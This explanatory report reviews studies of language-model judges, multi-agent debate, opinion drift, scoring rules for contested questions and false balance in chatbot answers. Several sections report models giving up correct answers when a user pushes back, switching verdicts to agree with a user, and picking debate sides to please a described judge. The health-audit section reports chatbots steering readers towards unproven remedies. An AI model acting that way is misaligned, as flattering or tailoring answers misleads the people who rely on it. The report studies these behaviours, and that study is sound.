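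The gap between scoring and comparing is easier to explain. When a judge scored the essays one at a time, their scores differed by only 1.13 points on average. A judge that slightly prefers one essay may give both an 8, but it will probably pick that one when it sees them side by side.

The judge also has a different task from the answering model. It chooses which assistant gave the better answer, rather than whether voting should be compulsory. A judge could choose the "for" essay because it is better written, without taking a position on voting. The drop from 72% to 11% for GPT-4o therefore doesn't prove that it abandoned a neutral position.

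### How much the judge brings to the verdict

To find out whether the verdicts depended on the judge or the debaters, Radharapu and colleagues had each model judge debates written by the others. How often a debate was declared a tie depended heavily on which model judged it and little on which models wrote it. They conclude that a judge keeps its initial stance however persuasive the debaters are.

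The tie rates support only part of that conclusion, because they show how often a judge took a side but not which side. The written verdicts are more direct evidence. Judges tended to favour saving more lives in moral dilemmas and relied on constitutional precedent in political disputes, such as whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens. They defaulted to "no" on scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary infections.

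When GPT-4o had only the words "yes" and "no" to compare, it declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon controversies because it judged both answers equally unhelpful. On the stories with two possible explanations, it declared a tie only 7% of the time. It seems to have had a firm view of the stories without reading any arguments, but to have taken sides on the controversies only when it had essays to read. Its verdicts on the controversies may depend partly on its own leaning and partly on which side it could argue better, which may itself depend on that leaning.

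Llama 3.1 8B was an exception to the general pattern. It gave neutral answers to 10% of the story questions but declared a tie in 59% of the debates about them. Its rate of neutral answers also rose with debate from 54% to 68% on national customs and from 45% to 60% on the Reddit disputes. Radharapu and colleagues suggest that debate may help the Llama models recognise that a competing view is valid. Another possibility is that a small model can't identify the better of two long arguments.

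### Dividing a budget

Agents do compromise when they disagree about an amount. Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *On the Principles behind Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems*, had 18 copies of a model decide whether an item should get full funding, partial funding or none. In each of 90 rounds, two randomly chosen agents read each other's opinions and restated their own. The item was either an unexplained "Thing A" or something with a good or bad reputation, such as affordable housing or "destructive bombs".

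With Llama 3 70B, the agents' final opinions were as follows:

| Starting opinions | Thing A: full / partial / none | Bombs: full / partial / none |
|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0% / 97% / 3% | 1% / 66% / 33% |
| Half full, half none | 3% / 82% / 16% | 3% / 35% / 62% |
| 16 of 18 full, one partial, one none | 7% / 93% / 0% | 2% / 15% / 83% |

In the second row, no agent initially favoured partial funding for Thing A, but four-fifths did by the end. They usually named a percentage between the two positions and justified it as a compromise or a balanced approach.

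The third row looks stranger than it is. "Partial" covers everything between nothing and the full amount. If the one agent that began with partial funding wanted half, the group's average at the start was about 92%:

(16 × 100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 18 ≈ 92

Agents that repeatedly split the difference would all end up near that figure, as in older mathematical models of opinion averaging, and each would count as "partial". So the 93% in the table doesn't mean that a lopsided group settled on half.

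A multiple-choice version gives stronger evidence that agents are drawn to the middle. Instead of naming a percentage, agents had to pick full, partial or no funding. Most groups still agreed on partial funding unless all their agents had started with the same other option. This was true even for the bombs, where no agent in this version ended up choosing no funding.

Splitting the difference was arguably reasonable for Thing A, since the agents knew nothing about the item except that others disagreed about it. Compromise was less justified for the bombs. Llama's safety training pushed their funding towards zero, but its tendency to compromise preserved some of it, even though the only new consideration was another agent's opinion.

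The habit also depends on the model. When copies of Mistral 7B discussed Thing A, over 90% ended with no funding, mostly because they declined to name an amount. Cisneros-Velarde also found that Llama agents stopped compromising when the other agent seemed to offer no compelling reason to change.

### Discussions that drift into agreement

Most political disputes have no obvious percentage for the two sides to compromise on. In *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025), two copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, discussed 362 topics from an online forum where people ask others to try to change their minds. One copy played an analyst who cared about evidence, the other played an ethicist who cared about values, and neither was told to agree.

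Reza turned each agent's final statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the two lists were. The average similarity, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, was 0.880 after three rounds of discussion and 0.892 after seven. Reza interprets this as a strong tendency to seek consensus.

That may be right, but the measure is a weak test of it. "Voting should be compulsory" and "voting should not be compulsory" share a subject and nearly all their words, so they can get a high similarity score despite being opposites. A high score also doesn't show whether the agents compromised or one of them gave in. The extra four rounds added little. When two copies of a larger model both played contrarians, their final statements were much less alike, unless the moderator's role was to build consensus.

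Simulated political debates are more informative because researchers tracked each agent's position with numerical ratings. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, wrote life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents and had them debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Another agent's only instruction was "You are an American", so its answers indicated the model's own leaning. The agents regularly rated the seriousness of the problem under debate from 0 to 10, without seeing one another's ratings.

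The partisan agents moved towards the third agent's position, which hardly changed. On three topics that position was closer to the Democrats', so the Republican agents moved most. The two sides approached a common middle only on illegal immigration, where the model had no clear leaning. The drift continued when the researchers removed the third agent from the debate, and it occurred even when two Republican agents talked to each other. In a British experiment, by contrast, real partisans became more polarised after talking with their own side.

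Taubenfeld and colleagues changed the model's leaning to test whether it caused this. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and trained Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. When they repeated the debates with the original life stories, all the agents' positions shifted in the Republican direction. Before the training, the agent without a party rated the problem of racism 8.4 at the end of the debate. After the training, its final rating was between 1.9 and 5.1, depending on how much of the model the training could alter.

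On settled questions too, the drift follows the model's leaning whether or not that leaning is right, as with the biases that Okawa studied. Taubenfeld and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents moved towards scientifically accurate views. Their own agents at first moved towards greater concern about climate change, but after the Republican training, agents in the same debate showed less concern.

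Those were 2023 models, including GPT-3.5. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) used five others, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek R1. The debates lasted ten rounds, and another model scored each statement instead of the agents rating themselves. Republican agents again moved towards Democratic positions, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly stayed put, even though the partisans' stated aim was to win over the neutral agent. Early rounds leaned towards the side of the agent that spoke first, but this effect had mostly disappeared by the closing statements.

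The two studies disagree about like-minded groups. Bandaru and colleagues found that agents from the same party did reinforce one another on some topics. Agents therefore often drift towards the model's own leaning, but the influence of the other participants can sometimes outweigh this tendency.

### Debaters who argue against their own answer

If models have leanings, the stance assigned to a debater will sometimes contradict its own answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects who wins. They asked four models 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, five times each and took each model's most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

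Each model debated every other on both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four models won more often when they argued for their prior view. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, without being told that model's prior view, it rated the arguments against that view as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

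Carro and colleagues think the first result supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that arguing against a belief may take more elaboration, which can look like quality.

A simpler explanation is that the judge often shared the debaters' views. The researchers did not measure the judge's own answers, and they kept only questions on which all four debaters had stable views. On such questions, many models may favor the same answer. A debater arguing for its own view would then often be arguing for the judge's view too, and could win with the weaker argument.

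The judge's consistency fits this explanation. Across 24 verdicts on the same question, with different debaters and orders, it chose its more common answer 84.5% of the time on average. Coin tosses would give about 58%. After consultancies, the figure was 77.7%, compared with 64% for coin tosses, which is higher than 58% because each question had only eight verdicts. Some of the consistency may also come from the questions, since one answer was much easier to defend in some of the dilemmas.

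When debaters took turns, the second could reply to the first in every round, and the second won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Having both debaters write at the same time removes that advantage.

The study also shows that models free to choose a stance don't always choose the one that matches their prior view. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with the model's prior view, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, but rarely switched when no judge was described. A freely chosen answer is therefore evidence about the question only if the model didn't choose it to suit the audience.

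### Legal cases that divided the judges

When both answers in a case are defensible, a good judge has to be open to argument, since otherwise the hearing is pointless, but should not simply side with the best or the latest speaker. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how well models manage this, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented.

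Four models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Models in 20 different set-ups then acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and had to name a winner. Because each advocate appeared on either side at random, it should win about half the time if its skill makes no difference. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance from that half:

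persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the advocate's identity made no difference, and 0.5 means one advocate always won.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The table gives more detail for six judges. For the last column, each judge first decided the case without any arguments, then read only GPT-5.1's argument for the other side.

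| Judge | Wins by the stronger advocate in the most unequal pair | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed | Verdicts that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% |
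| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

A better argument ought to win more often, so a high figure in the first column is not necessarily a fault. To look for signs that the judges were responding to legal substance, Suttle and Lillis gave one copy of an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case and matched it against a copy without the summary. The copy with the summary won more than half the trials in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin (51% to 68%).

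They also had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments. The graduates agreed on only 100 pairs, so even trained people differ about what makes a legal argument persuasive. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges consistently put GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did, so the judges seem to have responded partly to features the graduates didn't value.

The order of the arguments has no legal relevance, so changes in the second column are harder to defend. Some of them are random variation. Without any arguments, Gemini gave its usual verdict 92% of the time, and at that rate up to 15% of repeated pairs of trials can disagree by chance. Its 11% may therefore have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so chance can explain at most about 6%, and its 18% suggests that order has a real effect.

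A low persuadability score can mislead. GPT-5-nano looks the least persuadable in the first column, but it changed most of its verdicts when the order was reversed or when it was given only one side. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, so opposed advocates cancelled out and its verdicts were partly random. The same weakness could explain why Llama 3.1 8B declared so many ties. The large commercial models changed few verdicts in either test, as a judge with its own view of the case would.

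In another version of the one-sided test, the conversation included the judge's own first verdict before the user argued for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its verdict 55% of the time instead of 11%, apparently to agree with the user. An advantage of hearing two advocates, even when no answer is clearly right, is that there is no single user to agree with.

These cases do not show whether the verdicts improved. *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień, 2026) tested a simulated courtroom and two other forms of discussion on legal questions with an answer key. Each changed roughly one answer in ten, but none was significantly more accurate than a single answer.

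### Why similar disagreements end differently

The form of the task can explain much of this. If two agents disagree about the fine for failing to vote, and one wants no fine while the other wants $100, they can settle on $50 without either conceding the principle. A judge who has to say whether voting should be compulsory has no such halfway point, so even a slight leaning decides the verdict. In open conversation, the agents are usually copies of one model with different instructions. As they talk, the instructions seem to lose influence and the leaning they share takes over, much like the hidden anchor that Pokharel and Dantu proposed for medical discussions.

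The effect of listing a middle option depends on the task. Agents choosing a budget from listed options usually chose partial funding, while judges who could declare a tie rarely did. Partial funding is a policy someone could carry out, but declaring a tie avoids the judge's task of finding the better answer.

No single experiment has compared all three tasks on the same issues with the same models, so this is an inference from studies that differ in many ways. It still suggests that when two agents end up at a middle position, it is useful to ask the model the same question without assigning it a stance. The answer helps show whether the agents compromised or the model leaned towards the middle all along, as it did on illegal immigration.

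### Whether a tie is the right result

Radharapu and colleagues treat neutrality as the desirable result on their benchmark, but they doubt that disagreement alone requires it. Their example is whether drinking alcohol is legal. The law differs between countries, so developers in different places may want different answers. Once the country is specified, the answer is known, and a tie would hide that.

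Disagreement can have other causes, which call for different responses. On the cranberry juice question, a model should say what the trials found and how reliable they are. "No" is too confident if the results are mixed, but calling it a tie is also wrong if they lean one way. Someone who asks whether they were wrong to dislike a Valentine's gift probably wants an opinion and can ignore it without harm. Appeal court judges have to decide the case, so they can't declare a tie even when the arguments are closely matched.

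A tie can be inaccurate even as a description of public opinion. The researchers count a tie as half a vote for each side, but people split as far as 70–30 on the benchmark's more lopsided questions. "Most people say yes, but a large minority disagrees" would be more accurate for those questions, and a judge that can only pick a winner or declare a tie cannot give that answer.

The case for ties is strongest when developers use a judge's verdicts to train another model, the use that most concerns Radharapu and colleagues. Suppose a judge only slightly prefers essays in favour of compulsory voting but picks them nine times out of ten. Training on those verdicts would strongly reward one side of a dispute about values. Ties would reward neither side, and the developer could then decide openly how the model should answer instead of leaving that to a preference nobody chose.

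## How the judging criterion changes the result

Suppose a judge reads two opposed answers about a factual claim and then thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true. The judge's best reply depends on how the reply will be scored.

### One belief under three scoring rules

The simplest rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, "true" earns 0.8 points on average and "false" earns 0.2, so the judge should say "true". It should say the same at 51% or 99%, so its answer doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

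Under a second rule, the Brier score, the judge states a probability r and pays a penalty equal to the squared gap between r and the outcome. The expected penalty is:

0.8 × (1 − r)² + 0.2 × r² = 0.16 + (r − 0.8)²

The penalty is smallest when r is 80%, so the judge does best by reporting exactly what it believes.

A third rule rewards approval from both camps in a public dispute. Suppose one camp is certain that the claim is true, the other is certain that it is false, and each camp's approval is 1 minus the squared distance between r and its own view. The average approval is then:

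1 − ½ × [(1 − r)² + r²] = 0.75 − (r − 0.5)²

This is highest when r is 50%. The table compares four replies. In the first column, a probability above 50% counts as "true", and if it is exactly 50%, a coin toss decides.

| Reply | Points for being right | Expected squared error (lower is better) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "80% likely" | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
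| "50–50" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| "False" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Only the approval rule rewards false balance. Its formula doesn't include the judge's own 80%, so "50–50" would remain the best reply even if the judge were 99.9% sure. A vague reply such as "The question is complex and research continues" may do even better. Neither camp denies any of it, so both might prefer it to a number.

This result assumes that each camp approves of replies close to what it already believes. If the sceptical camp read the evidence and moved to 60%, the best reply would move to 80%, halfway between 60% and 100%. Evidence therefore affects which reply wins approval only to the extent that it changes the camps' beliefs.

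The first two rules can't be applied to whether voting should be compulsory, because there is no outcome to score the answers against. Approval can be measured on any question, which makes it attractive for contested ones.

Harsh penalties for mistakes can also push a judge towards the middle. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses five, and a tie earns nothing. A judge that is 80% sure that a claim is true would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should declare a tie. It should answer only when it is more than 83% sure.

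### Whether judges apply the criterion

These calculations assume the judge follows its given rule. Researchers can check this by changing the judge's instructions while keeping the answers fixed.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the judging criterion. They used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots with criteria written by doctors. One criterion might require the reply to give the right starting dose of a drug. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged whether each reply met its criterion. Another model then rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the judge assessed the same reply again.

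A judge that applied the criterion should have changed its verdict every time. It did so for only 16.8% of the replies from one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of those from another, Llama. In nearly all the other cases, it marked the reply as failing both versions of the criterion. Some of those verdicts may be correct. For example, if one version requires the right dose and the other a wrong dose, a reply that mentions no dose fails both.

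A second test shows that this judge was generally weak. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and had a model write one reply that met it and one that broke it. The published counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the replies written to meet the criterion and 40% of those written to break it. If a judge barely distinguishes between these replies, reversing the criterion won't change its verdicts much. Stronger judges may do far better, but a developer who changes an instruction from "reward neutrality" to "reward truth" can't assume that the verdicts will change to match. Developers can check this quickly by reversing the criterion on a few clear cases.

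Bagaria and colleagues also trained a program to predict the verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the reply. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They take this as a sign that the wording of a criterion influences the judge. The accuracy may also partly reflect that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which the program could learn even if the judge had no faults.

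Most developers adjust a criterion rather than reverse it. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, gave five judge models three versions of the same instructions for choosing between two answers:

- The standard version told them to choose the better or correct answer.
- The strict version told them that an answer with any material error of fact, or any material failure to follow instructions, should lose.
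- The evidence-first version told them to check factual support and compliance with the instructions before choosing.

In one case, a user asked for an eight-character password, and one of the two suggestions had ten characters. A judge told to pick the "better" answer might prefer the longer password because it is harder to guess, but the strict version requires the judge to reject it. Given two essays on global warming, a judge using the standard version could prefer a well-written essay with a false conclusion, which the strict version rules out. As with judges who have to check a critic's claims, the instruction helps only if the judge can follow it.

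Ba and colleagues treat a verdict as less trustworthy if a judge's confidence shifts a lot when the instructions or the order of the answers change. They combine this sign with two others, how undecided the panel is and how well each judge's confidence fits the other judges' responses, into a risk score that doesn't require an answer key. On a test of instruction-following called LLMBar, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 37% of the time overall, but 24% in the half of cases with the lowest risk scores. They don't report how often changing the instructions alone altered a verdict.

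### Fixing the criterion in advance

A judge may also change its criterion from one comparison to the next. Suppose it prefers answer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. Each choice has a reason, but the three choices can't be combined into a ranking.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had the judge write down its criteria for each question, then use them in every comparison between pairs of the six answers. The share of verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places fell by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%.

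The gains are modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 models in the main test, contradicted itself on 25% of pairs when the answers were of similar quality. A 16% reduction would bring that to about 21%. A consistent judge can also be wrong, for example if it always prefers the longer answer. Feng and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.9 between consistency and accuracy across models, but this doesn't show that making one model more consistent makes it more accurate.

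Fixing the criterion in advance also helps when the answers are opposed, because otherwise a judge could demand strong evidence from the one it dislikes and praise the other for its open-mindedness.

### The same challenge from a user

In an ordinary conversation, nobody gives the model a judging criterion, but it may act as if pleasing the user were one. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator* by presenting the same disagreement in two ways.

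The study used multiple-choice questions on which two models gave different answers. The first model was right on about half of them. In one setup, a user's next message gave the first model the other model's full reasoning and told it to weigh that reasoning against its own earlier analysis. In the other, the first model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. The table shows how often the first model switched to the other answer.

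| Model | Gave up a right answer: user | Gave up a right answer: side by side | Corrected a wrong answer: user | Corrected a wrong answer: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
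| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |

Seven of the eight models gave up right answers more often when the challenge came from a user, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini gave them up less often. User challenges also led to more corrections of wrong answers, so these models were more likely to change an answer whether it was right or wrong.

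Because the models started out right about half the time, the two effects nearly cancelled out. On average, accuracy rose by about 11 points after a user's challenge and 12 after a side-by-side comparison. The result would be worse for a model that is usually right. If the model had been right in 80% of the disagreements, the same switching rates would have lowered its accuracy by about 23 points after a challenge and 14 after a comparison.

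When the user wrote only "The answer should be C", without giving reasons, the models gave up 76% of their right answers on average, compared with 45% when they read the full reasoning. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because the version with full reasoning told the model to weigh both sides, while a model could take the short version as a correction it should accept. Suttle and Lillis saw a similar effect in legal cases, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict far more often when a user argued against a verdict it had already given.

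Kim and Khashabi suggest that people who want to correct a model should start a new conversation and have it evaluate the two answers. This turns a challenge into a comparison with a stated criterion. It helps most with models that tend to change their answers when challenged, although several of these models still abandoned more than a third of their right answers when both answers were presented side by side.

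### Approval from opposing groups

Approval was a poor criterion for the factual claim in the derivation, but it is easier to justify when a group has to live with a shared decision. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an early system for such decisions in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about public deliberation.

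Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a social or political question. A model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose a statement with broad predicted support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants chose the system's statements over those written by human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together.

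The system didn't check facts. If every member of a group shared a mistake, a statement repeating it could win unanimous support. This matters less for a group deciding whether to support compulsory voting than for one deciding what causes global warming.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines neutrality for chatbots by how much each side approves of an answer. An answer is a candidate only if no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the candidate with the most equal approval from both sides. A refusal to answer might please both sides equally, but it wouldn't count as neutral if another answer pleased both more.

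They tested the definition on 20 American policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and carbon taxes, with 200 questions based on Reddit posts. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. In total, 7,434 people stated their own positions and rated four answers each. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was as follows:

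| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues. Each side approved of it only slightly less than an answer that favored that side, so people who disagree about a policy can often agree on a good answer about it. Grok's usual answer was almost equally popular with both sides, but other answers were more popular with both.

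Some results differ sharply from the averages. On abortion, approval from the conservative side was 26 points lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued the conservative case. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who disapprove of including the other side at all. One participant rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin", a complaint about false balance on a question the researchers treat as a matter of values.

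On average, participants rated an answer that argued only their own side almost exactly as fair as the balanced one. One camp's fairness ratings may therefore show little more than whether that camp likes the answer. Comparing both camps' ratings is more informative, because an answer that favors only one side will score badly with the other.

Stray and colleagues chose questions about values because they think any definition of neutrality must deal with irresolvable differences in values as well as disputes of fact. They acknowledge that approval is not the same as truth, but expect it to push models towards accuracy anyway, because people would object to misleading arguments from the other side. The derivation shows that these objections help only if people can recognise a misleading argument and are willing to change their minds about a sound one. If they object to any argument for the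 other side, the best-scoring answer is again the one in the middle. The researchers leave this question to future experiments.

It is also hard to decide which sides deserve a place. Stray and colleagues suggest using the number of people who hold each view. If an answer has room for four positions, any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population would be entitled to one. This rule is reasonable for an answer about compulsory voting. But if a quarter of a country's people denied that human activity causes global warming, the rule would still include their view, regardless of the measurements.

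### Equal help for opposite requests

Another way to test neutrality is to ask a model for help with both sides and compare the results. In a test of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, a judge model grades responses to pairs of matching requests for opposite positions. The tested model passes if it helps both sides equally well or declines both.

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, applied this method to 11 models in 16 languages. Their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded 12,318 pairs of texts on 14 topics and rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. All 11 models did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where 60% to 75% of pairs were even. When a pair was uneven, the text supporting the named position was the better one more than 11 times as often as the text opposing it.

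The overall share of pairs rated uneven depends on the judge. It ranged from 2.8% to 14.1% across three judge models, though they agreed much more on which topics were worst.

The climate result may partly come from the wording of the requests. One of the five templates was "Prepare a report", followed by a word such as "supporting" or "opposing" and then the topic, so some requests were for a report "opposing climate change". A model could reasonably respond with an environmentalist report, although the researchers intended the opposite.

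Even when requests are clear, checking whether a model helps both sides equally doesn't measure whether its answers are true. A model that writes equally persuasive essays for and against human-caused warming could get full marks. That score is appropriate for a tool that helps students practise debating. But if the model adds a note to the second essay saying that its conclusion contradicts the evidence, the judge may mark the pair as uneven. In the study, texts opposing a position contained more hedging than texts supporting it. The test can't distinguish hedging caused by political bias from hedging caused by weak evidence.

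### Editorial rules

Rules that depend on the request can avoid this problem. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, developed such rules from interviews with senior experts in fields such as journalism, law and foreign policy. The judge first classifies the request and then applies the rules for that type:

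| Request | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| "Is human activity the main cause of recent warming?" (factual) | An accurate answer that doesn't treat strong and weak evidence as equal |
| "Should voting be compulsory?" (a question about what ought to happen) | A balanced account that doesn't steer the reader |
| "Write an essay against compulsory voting" (a directed request) | The essay the user asked for, since refusing counts as a failure of neutrality |
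| "Why do scientists keep lying about warming?" (a loaded question) | A correction of the false premise, without overcorrecting |

The types and requirements come from Forum AI's rules, but the examples are illustrations. Under these rules, the same one-sided essay would pass as a reply to the third request but fail as a reply to the second. The rules also penalise "nuance" used to disguise a one-sided answer, and they count false equivalence between well-supported and poorly supported claims as a failure.

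To test the rules, two experts independently judged about 160 replies as neutral or not. Their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the two verdicts were about equally common, the experts agreed on roughly 86% of the replies. The automated judge's F1 score against the experts' final verdicts was 0.86. The company tested its own product. It doesn't report separate results for false equivalence, so the judge could do well overall and still miss many cases of false balance.

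Goldfarb and colleagues also compared a judge that used expert rules with two that used criteria AI coding agents wrote for themselves. When judging the quality of cited sources, the judge with expert rules agreed with experts far better about which sources were problematic, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two. But the company had tuned that judge on experts' verdicts and didn't use those verdicts for the other two, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the rules. It also doesn't cover neutrality.

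The exact wording of such rules also affects the result. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes Forum AI's test of how models report the news. The test's fact-checkers mark a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it. They mark everything else as true, including ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement.

The fact-checking rule protects models from penalties on questions that experts haven't resolved, but it can also hide false certainty. The economists in Koehler's experiment were split over whether a higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Under this rule, a confident yes and a confident no could both count as true. Scoring by squared error would penalise both in the long run, because it rewards a model for stating how uncertain it is.

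### Deciding first whether a question is settled

A simpler version of this approach uses a judge that first classifies the question as settled or contested. It then rewards the supported answer to a settled question, or a fair account of the different views on a contested one.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 questions are settled and 300 are contested, and the two-step judge's first step classifies 90% of each kind correctly. The judge would then apply the wrong criterion to 100 questions. A judge that always required balance would do so on 700, and one that always picked a winner on 300. The two-step judge applies the wrong criterion least often if it classifies more than 70% of these questions correctly.

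The main objection is that the first step only moves the difficulty to deciding whether a question is settled or contested. People who deny human-caused warming will call that question contested, while the participant who saw only one side to school vouchers would call that question settled. If a model classifies the questions, its own leaning may affect the labels, and a wrong label affects every later step. Mistakes are also likely to be concentrated in the most disputed questions, where they matter most, so an average accuracy of 90% could be misleading.

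Every judge has to treat a question as either contested or settled, even if it has no explicit step for deciding which. It treats every question as contested if it always demands balance, or as settled if it always picks a winner. Labeling each question in a separate first step lets other people inspect and challenge the labels. Developers can also test this step on questions whose status is clear before they rely on it for harder ones.

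The reply is stronger if the judge classifies individual claims instead of whole questions. Stray and colleagues treat carbon taxes as a matter of values and point out that facts and values are deeply entangled in most controversies, but many of the parts can still be separated. One test is whether two people who agreed about all the measurements could still disagree. If so, the remaining disagreement is about values, and the number of people who hold each view is a sensible guide to which positions to include. For a factual claim, the guide should be the evidence.

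Two labels are still too few, because some factual claims are neither settled nor matters of value. For example, when the question is how the minimum wage affects employment, the judge should reward an answer that reports the uncertainty. On carbon taxes, a good answer could say that 93% of the economists in Koehler's table agreed that such a tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules. It could then explain why people who accept this still disagree about who should bear the cost.

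## False balance in ordinary chatbot answers

Most chatbot users ask a question and read one answer. The rate of false balance in those answers is the baseline for measuring the effect of any two-sided procedure. For example, a synthesis of two essays might treat the cause of global warming as an open question 10% of the time. The procedure has added 8 percentage points if the same chatbot does so 2% of the time when asked directly, and nothing if the direct rate is also 10%.

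### Health questions that invite a bad answer

In April 2026 the medical journal BMJ Open published an audit by Tiller and colleagues of the chatbots Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects prone to misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The graders paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

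Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 75 answers (30%) were somewhat problematic and 49 (19.6%) were highly problematic. Neither BMJ Group nor CIDRAP reports how many of these contained false balance. Under these criteria, false balance could have affected at most about half of the 250 answers, and the real share may be much smaller because some problematic answers may only have had facts wrong or missing.

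HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* reports that chatbots asked about alternatives to chemotherapy often said the alternatives were unproven, then suggested acupuncture, herbal remedies and special diets anyway. Some directed people to clinics that offer them. The researchers called this false balance, although it differs from the newspaper kind, in which two experts get equal space. The chatbots described the evidence correctly but spent most of the answer on the less supported side.

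The form of the question may encourage this. Open-ended prompts, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Asking for alternatives to chemotherapy presupposes that some are worth listing, whereas a chatbot can easily answer "no" when asked whether herbs cure cancer. The chatbots wrote confidently and with few caveats throughout, so their tone did not help readers spot the problematic answers.

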